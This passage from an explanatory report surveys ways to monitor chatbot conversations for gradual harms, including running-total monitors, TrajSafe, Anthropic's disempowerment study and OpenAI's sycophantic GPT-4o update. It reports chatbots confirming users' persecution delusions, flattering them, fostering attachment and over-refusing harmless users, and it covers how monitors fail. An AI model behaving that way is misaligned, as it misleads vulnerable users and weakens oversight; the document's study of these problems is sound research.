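where g is a systematic tendency that may pull the model back, η is random variation and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. The experiments are stronger evidence than the conceptual argument, but they measure the model and not the user's beliefs. A running total could work in either case. If the drift levels off above k, the total keeps rising until the alarm sounds. If it levels off below k, the monitor stays silent however long the conversation lasts.

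### Monitors that predict harm or steer the reply

*SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict when AI agents will break a safety rule. It treats a task as a series of moves between states, with a violation as a final state. For example, suppose that at each step after reading private data, an agent has a 10% chance of leaking it, a 20% chance of finishing safely, and a 70% chance of continuing. Its chance of eventually leaking the data is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third, so a monitor might step in as soon as the agent reads the data. The system detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning.

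This works for agents because a leak is a definite event, but it would be hard to say at which message a user became dependent on a chatbot. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) applies forecasting to chat, but uses dialogues with a marked point of failure. A model lengthened these dialogues, with instructions to extend the build-up in the harmful ones and never let the benign ones end in harm, so they are easier to sort into harmful and benign than most real conversations.

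*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents TrajSafe, a monitor that steers a chatbot. Before each reply, a small language model reads the conversation and its own earlier instructions, then decides whether to give the chatbot a new one. It can instruct the chatbot to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, redirect the conversation to a safer goal or refuse. Unlike CUSUM, TrajSafe keeps no numerical total.

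Guo and colleagues trained and tested TrajSafe with AI models playing the users. Some pursued a harmful goal in small steps, and others had harmless goals that sounded sensitive. During training, the monitor earned a reward:

reward = ½ × (1 − harm) + ½ × restraint

Restraint is highest when the monitor never intervenes with a harmless user and intervenes once or twice with a malicious one. The table shows results for 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios.

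| Chatbot | Harmful result with malicious users, without / with TrajSafe | Unnecessary refusals to harmless users, without / with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% / 9.8% | 8.9% / 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% / 0.8% | 21.2% / 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% / 0.8% | 12.3% / 15.1% |

When the malicious users put their whole goal into one message, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer only 9.8% of the time, so spreading the request over several turns made a large difference. The best of the ordinary safety classifiers cut Llama's harmful results to 29.5% but raised unnecessary refusals to 55.5%. That classifier also received the whole conversation, so access to the history can't explain TrajSafe's advantage, which probably comes from its training and wider choice of responses. TrajSafe made each turn about a third slower.

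TrajSafe's design could carry over to cooperative use. A monitor could detect that a user has asked for reassurance about the same colleague twenty times and prompt the chatbot to suggest another explanation, without blocking the user or ending the chat. Cooperative users also have little reason to evade the monitor, whereas Guo and colleagues expect attackers to look for ways around it.

The trained monitor itself would probably help little. A user who wants career advice and slowly slips into a delusion has a harmless goal, and training rewarded the monitor for staying silent when the goal was harmless. Asking about the user's purpose also works less well, because a deluded user can answer honestly without revealing a problem. A developer would have to retrain the monitor on conversations in which people with harmless goals came to harm. TrajSafe has also been tested only on text within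 a single session.

*AI Psychosis* reports the closest test for cooperative users. Adjusting the chatbot's replies to a score of the user's delusional language could weaken or even reverse the rise in that language. The score covered only the user's latest message, so the method needed no long memory. A per-message score may be enough to slow a spiral if it measures the right thing and the chatbot uses it to adjust every reply.

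### When the user starts a new chat

Many conversations end long before a total reaches its limit. Suppose the man who suspects his colleagues opens a new chat every evening for six months and sends 25 messages that each score 0.3. With k = 0.2, his total reaches 2.5 each evening and returns to zero the next day, so the alarm never sounds. If the monitor carries the total over, the alarm sounds on the second evening, at the fifth message.

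To track risk across sessions, a company has to recognise returning users and store something about them. A running risk total is a single number that reveals little about the user, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it what had gone wrong or whether the classifier had misclassified a joke. Keeping the messages lets a reviewer check, but it intrudes more on the user's privacy.

Business customers often want their AI supplier to keep none of their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, while the company's existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention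 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic was then requiring business users of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention.

Both companies were mainly concerned with misuse. OpenAI's example was someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, where people are more likely to seek companionship. A 30-day record would also be too short to show a change that takes half a year.

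#### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. The notes carry over from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, but OpenAI does not say how long it keeps them. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a note and how much earlier context it should include.

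The company tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The figures are increases in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Type of risk | Within one long conversation | Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI also updated the model's training, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. The missing baseline rates also make the results hard to judge. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, with ChatGPT still failing in 70% of the test conversations, or from 60% to 90%, with it failing in 10%.

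In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. A factual mistake in a note can affect later chats. If a novelist asks about poisons and a note wrongly records that she plans to use them, ChatGPT may respond too cautiously to her next harmless question. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, but a few cases like hers might not show up in an average over everyday chats.

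The summaries do not cover delusion or dependence, although these are the harms most likely to develop over many separate chats. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### Where trajectory monitors break

The total can only detect a harm that the message scores measure. If x comes from a self-harm classifier, a message about awakening a conscious machine might score 0.02, and with k = 0.2 the total stays at zero after a thousand such messages. In the 19 people's chat logs, such a monitor would have missed nearly all of the delusional messages. When a pupil copies correct algebra answers, the chat contains no harmful content for the monitor to add up.

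A developer can add a score for delusional language, but fiction and role-play can also raise it. A novelist who spends three months writing a paranoid narrator with a chatbot would have a higher total than most people who are actually paranoid. Adding up more messages does not help, because the classifier mistakes fiction for delusion each time. If the developer excludes fiction, the monitor will miss people like the screenwriter who fell in love with one of their own characters.

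Totals are also kept for each account rather than each person. Someone may have separate accounts for work and home, use a chatbot without logging in, or move to another company's product after an update makes the old one less friendly. Each time, the total starts from zero. A couple who share an account have a joint total, so the husband's cheerful recipe requests can offset his wife's messages about a conspiracy.

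Slow changes that look like normal behavior are the hardest to detect. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Over time, participants used the chatbot for a wider range of topics and disclosed more kinds of personal data. The rate at which the chatbot presented itself in human terms doubled over the period. A monitor that treated growing disclosure or more human-sounding replies as warning signs would flag many people who were just getting used to a new tool.

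If the developer raises k to allow for this, the monitor also misses people whose growing use is a sign of trouble. One person may start chatting at three in the morning because she has a new baby, and another because he has stopped seeing his friends. Unless they mention the reason, their totals will rise at the same rate.

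## Classifiers that judge the whole course of a conversation

A conversation-arc classifier reads the whole transcript, whereas a running total keeps only a number for each message. This should help with the novelist, whose messages about her paranoid narrator may look like those of someone who believes he is being followed. A model that has read her opening request for help with a thriller can discount that resemblance. It can also distinguish a user who argues with the chatbot from one who accepts every reply. However, someone has to define a bad conversation in writing, and a capable model has to read a lot of text.

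Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied this method to 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service for consumers, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for disempowerment, which by their definition takes three forms: a person believes things that are false, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation pushes the user in one of these directions:

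- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, for example whether she is a bad daughter.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

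The classifier also rates four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not harmful in themselves: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it in daily life, and vulnerability, for example after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to understand their situation or act on their values. A pupil who copies correct algebra answers would therefore normally get the lowest rating.

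### The written scale

Each of the seven qualities has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For reality distortion, letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, validating questionable beliefs is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Under the full instructions, the classifier should consider how often this happens, how much is at stake, whether the chatbot hedges, and whether the user pushes back. One instance in every 5 to 10 messages is clearly a problem, while one in every 15 to 20 may be only mild. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play. Tarot cards are fine as a prompt for reflection, but not if the chatbot treats them as evidence about whether to take a medicine.

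To write the scale, Sharma and colleagues had a language model summarise conversations that users had rated, then grouped the summaries to find recurring patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated examples for a researcher to classify, until the model judged the boundaries clear.

*FIGS* (2026), which tests for sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, uses a different scale. A judge gives a 2 for a fault that changing one clause would fix, and a 4 for a fault that is central to the reply or persists across turns. Repetition can raise the rating on both scales.

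### From transcripts to ratings

The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, so the study is about cooperative use. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read each remaining conversation and rated the seven qualities. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message.
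3. Opus wrote a short description of how the user and the chatbot had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers could study these summaries without reading anyone's chats.

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Quality | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
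| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations each day. The risk also depends heavily on the topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary), but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which make up about 40% of use.

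In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It mostly agreed with what users already believed and rarely made things up. In most of the reality distortion groups, the problem worsened as the conversation went on.

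The other two kinds of distortion usually stayed constant throughout a conversation. In one group, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, adding emojis and telling users to wait three or four hours before sending. The fiftieth message is much like the first, so a monitor that detects only change would miss it.

#### Signs of actual harm

Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. In a further 0.018%, or about 270, users showed signs of having acted against their values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude wrote and then expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The study found no signs of actual value judgement distortion.

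Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable, but they could check these particular classifiers against only a handful of real examples. The transcripts also can't show whether someone who ended a relationship would have done so anyway.

#### Users like the riskier conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because people who are sure of a false belief are grateful for the help.

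A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, even though users seemed to prefer such replies.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could come from newer models, users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, or a change in who gives ratings.

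### How accurate are the ratings?

One person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven qualities, which gave 350 ratings to compare with the model's. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. With only one human labeller, it is also impossible to tell how often two people would have agreed.

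The rarest ratings are the hardest to trust. The severe reality distortion rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false severe ratings. Checking fifty conversations, which the researchers chose to include many severe cases, can't rule out an error rate that small.

The screening model also wrongly discards some conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those the full classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one of the seven qualities. This share may differ in ordinary traffic because the test used conversations that people had chosen to rate.

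The group summaries showed that the classifier for authority projection, which should find users who treat the chatbot as their superior, also mistakenly flagged users who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates, and the evidence supports that description. The difference between conversations about relationships and those about software is large enough that it would remain despite a good deal of misclassification, but it is uncertain whether severe cases are 1 in 1,300 or 1 in 3,000.

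### Each conversation on its own

The study's main limitation is that it rates each conversation in isolation. Suppose a woman asks Claude every evening whether her partner's latest text is manipulative. If she does this in one long chat, the transcript shows her regularly relying on the chatbot for value judgements, which is moderate on the scale. If she opens a new chat each evening, each transcript contains a single question and the rating is probably mild or none, even though her situation is the same.

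Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so the rates can't show how many people are affected. Seventy mild conversations might come from seventy people who each asked once or from one person who asked every evening for ten weeks. The researchers recommend that future studies follow users across sessions and interview them.

A company could combine the two methods by adding up conversation ratings instead of message scores. If a mild rating counts as 1 and the allowance is 0.5, the woman's total would reach 10 after twenty evenings. The company would have to store a rating of her personal life under her account. Anthropic writes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and that studying disempowerment at the user level could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns.

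### Judges that start from the user's mood

A written scale can detect only the problems its designers thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method at OpenAI that starts from the user's reaction instead. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it for signs that the user's mood got worse. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused the change, and quote the evidence. Models then group the results into common themes.

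In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should clear cells in particular columns or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported that it had deleted all their data. The judge could identify the mistake only because the user came back and described it.

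In another, ChatGPT ended almost every message for eight turns by asking whether it should continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. The user eventually told it to stop. No single question is worth flagging, so this is a small but clear example of a problem that exists only in the conversation as a whole.

The judges also picked up known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's, without instructions on what to look for. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was better than the older o3, and o3 was better than o1, both at estimating severity and on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. GPT-5 is now well over a year old, so current models probably do better.

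Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful sign to look for first, but searching for it alone would miss other violations. If mood worsened in one conversation in ten, for example, the search would find only 2/11, or 18%, of the conversations with violations and miss the other 82%.

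#### Happy users send no signal

Classifiers that first look for worsening mood would miss conversations like that of a man who becomes more and more excited about his supposed mathematical breakthrough. His mood doesn't worsen until the belief collapses, which may take weeks or never happen. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that he is typical, since people who adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly.

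They could also pick out conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations through its privacy-preserving analysis tool. A University of Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. A chatbot that tells the mathematician his proof is wrong may well upset him. The judge's second step, working out whether the chatbot did anything wrong, should clear most such cases, but it can't recover conversations that the first step left out.

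### How many people show signs of trouble?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users, rather than conversations, that show signs of serious problems. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people using a figure of more than 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
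|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. The two suicide figures are also based on different definitions, because the share of messages includes implicit signs while the share of users includes only explicit ones.

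OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania isn't comparable to the 0.076% of conversations in which Claude might severely distort someone's view of reality. OpenAI counts users with signs of illness, whatever ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues count conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour was part of the problem. OpenAI also notes that such symptoms occur in every society, so its estimates don't show how many people became ill through ChatGPT.

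OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that for events this rare, small changes in method can affect the results considerably. It also has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. Even clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

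A narrower question can make a classifier's results easier to use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. A filter that reads one reply can't assess whether Claude kept its position, because that requires comparing its replies before and after the challenge.

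Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users also pushed back most in these conversations, doing so in 21% of them compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

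The 25% for relationships is the share of advice conversations with any sycophancy, while the 8% in Sharma and colleagues' study is the share of all conversations on relationships and lifestyle with at least moderate disempowerment potential. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. For example, flattery that a user ignores would count toward the 25% but perhaps not the 8%.

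Anthropic used the results to write artificial relationship conversations with the same kinds of pushback, which it included in the training of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the new models, it gave them real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic and had them write the next reply. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so the new training data may not account for all of the improvement.

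In 22% of the study's conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals. But the researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked without it.

### When a model judges its own family

In all these studies, a company's models helped judge conversations with the same company's chatbot. In Sharma and colleagues' study, Claude helped set the boundaries of the scale, screened the conversations, rated them and described the results. About 97% of the conversations were with Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 was also the judge.

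*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises several studies in which AI judges favoured text from their own model family, though in a simple comparison, a preference for better answers can look like bias. Bias can also affect how a model writes test cases. In a small experiment with invented dialogues, researchers noticed that Claude seemed more willing to portray a chatbot behaving badly when they called the chatbot GPT-5 instead of Claude.

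A bias that the judge shares with the chatbot is harder to find. If a chatbot has learned to respond to distress with warm validation, a judge with similar training may rate those responses highly. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) describes such responses, which seem empathetic but reinforce harmful thinking, and warns that a general-purpose judge may have the same bias as the systems it evaluates. The judge and the chatbot would then agree, but *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement between related models is not independent verification.

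Using another company's model as the judge helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. It also cites evidence that a jury of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. But a jury can't correct a mistake that all its members make. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found one such mistake. AI judges' ratings of a model's behavior matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same text did not.

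*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives an example from simulated emergency consultations. Two clinicians and a panel of three AI judges classified 95 conversations, and they agreed almost perfectly on whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. But one clinician labeled 5% of the conversations as avoidance and the other labeled 11%, while the panel never used that label. A developer who checked only the main result would have concluded that the AI judges could replace the clinicians.

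*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also provides evidence that the choice of judge matters little. It ranked 26 models by how often their replies broke a set of design requirements, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The ranking barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude. This is good evidence against strong favouritism, since a judge that favoured its own model family should have moved that family up the list. It is weaker evidence against shared blind spots, because judges that all overlooked the same faults in every model would still produce similar rankings while underestimating how often the models broke the requirements.

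When classifiers judge whole conversations, comparisons are therefore more reliable than absolute rates. Claude rated relationship conversations as riskier than coding ones, and a different judge would probably do the same, but it might not reproduce the 0.076% rate. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions, so other companies can apply the same scale to their own chatbots. The most useful check would be to have several people, as well as models from different companies, rate a few thousand conversations that users have agreed to share.

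Privacy makes that check difficult on ordinary traffic. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, nobody could read the conversations behind the results, so it was hard to notice when a badly worded question had miscategorized conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people used the chatbots differently.

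### Studying past conversations and acting during one

Most of this work analyzes conversations that have already ended. The results can improve the next model or show a company where problems are common, but they come too late to help the people who had those conversations.

Judging a conversation is also easier after it ends, because by then the user may have written that the macro deleted everything or that they regret sending the message. A live classifier has to judge the macro before anyone has run it. The severity scale also delays live detection, because a sustained pattern is part of what makes a case severe. Several of the scale's examples of severe reality distortion involve 40 or more messages. A live system could act on mild ratings instead, but they occur in about one conversation in 60 for reality distortion alone, and many of those conversations would not become more serious.

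*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a detector designed for live use. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a fan's to a television character. Claude wrote 30 dialogues of 20 messages each, ten with a parasocial relationship, ten with only sycophancy from the chatbot, and ten with neither. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 read the dialogue so far and voted five times on whether it was parasocial.

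| Votes needed to block | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked by mistake | Neutral dialogues blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the first row is weak evidence. With so few dialogues, a detector that misses one parasocial conversation in ten on average would still catch all ten about a third of the time. One that wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in twenty would let all twenty through about as often. The same model family also wrote and judged the dialogues, and the signs of a parasocial relationship were obvious. The detector usually recognised the relationship within the first three exchanges, and once from an opening message that called the chatbot "the only source I trust now". Real attachment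 may take months to develop and look like ordinary friendliness at first.

The other two rows show that the detector confused flattery with attachment once it needed fewer votes, even though a chatbot can flatter a user who isn't attached to it. A developer who wanted to intervene only in cases of attachment would also interrupt many users who weren't attached.

Cost is another obstacle. Each turn has two messages and each message gets five votes, so the judge reads the conversation ten times for every reply the chatbot writes, and the detector uses about ten times as many tokens as a standard chatbot. A company could save money by using a small screening model, as Sharma and colleagues did, or by checking only every twenty turns, but either change would let some cases through or catch them later.

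Catching them later matters because chatbots often fail to correct themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Opus 4.5 recovered much better in conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, where it responded appropriately 91% of the time. A live classifier that detects a delusional conversation may do little good unless it also changes how the chatbot writes its next reply.

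## Measuring people's wellbeing instead of their messages

A classifier that reads a whole conversation may detect that a chatbot flattered a woman for two hours, but it can't detect whether she was lonelier a month later, so somebody has to ask her. A wellbeing metric may be a validated scale (a questionnaire that researchers have checked against other evidence), a record of behaviour (such as how many people she met that week), or a follow-up some months later. An exam taken without AI also counts, because it measures what pupils can do on their own.

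Companies can tell what people like from ratings and return visits, and how people sound from the wording of their messages. They have far less data on people's wellbeing, which neither source shows. For example, someone in a delusional spiral may be delighted with the chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

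A simple example shows how little it can take. Suppose training combines two signals:

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 3 points lower on user ratings. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply leads by (1 − w) − 3w = 1 − 4w, so it wins when ratings have a weight of 20% but loses at 30%.

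Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, which compared the new version with the current one among a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the replies of one candidate version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

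OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off". None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good metrics, and it relied on the metrics. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but a model that flattered well-meaning people could pass all of these checks.

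The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began replacing the model with an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

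OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version was a March update that was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI kept the March update partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. Public complaints had exposed a sudden jump in flattery, but they were less useful for detecting a milder level that people were already used to.

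OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good, but the commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people also return to things they depend on, and a count of visits can't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

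A wellbeing survey would probably not have stopped this release, because loneliness or dependence can take weeks to change. A direct test for sycophancy would have been quicker, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Surveys are more useful for finding out which behaviours to test for.

### When people prefer what does not help them

The preference for sycophancy seen with the April update also appears outside that company's ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

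In a separate experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or joined a group without AI. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, at 0.20 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread between people. The groups spent about as much time with other people, but the sycophantic chatbot changed what people compared those interactions with, because it made them feel nearly as understood as their friends and family did.

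Preferences can also change with time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activations of an open model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap shrank to 4 points.

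People still became more attached over the month. Their sadness when conversations ended grew, and it grew faster with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern also found in addiction. Across the experiment, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. Yet after a month, these versions had no discernible effect on validated measures of emotional or social health.

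The relationship-seeking model was most appealing in the first few days, so an A/B test that ended then would have missed the later decline. A company that measured only return visits might never notice that decline, because people who want a chatbot more will keep opening it.

### Cheerful messages

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how the tone of people's messages changed during conversations. Out of about 4.5 million conversations, the researchers selected 131,484 that were motivated by emotional or psychological needs. In those with at least six user messages, they scored the user's tone from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared the last three user messages with the first three. Conversations that involved coaching, counselling, companionship or personal advice typically ended slightly more positively than they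 began.

This is some evidence that downward spirals within a single chat are not common, but only weak evidence that people were better off. Someone who opens with "my landlord is evicting me" and closes with "thanks, I'll call the council" has become more positive, but she may still lose her home. Anthropic acknowledges that people often describe a problem first and use more neutral language later, which could produce the rise by itself. It also warns that the study measured the language people used, not their emotional states, and had no data on individual users over time. The study did not examine delusions, where cheerful messages may be a bad sign.

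Kirk and colleagues measured people's mood directly, before and after every conversation, and followed the same people for a month. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot left people in a slightly better mood than the other versions did, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit faded over the weeks and did not lead to measurably better health. At the end, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse among people assigned to discuss emotional topics than among those assigned to discuss politics. That gap is tiny, and the emotional group did no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once.

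### OpenAI and MIT's month-long trial

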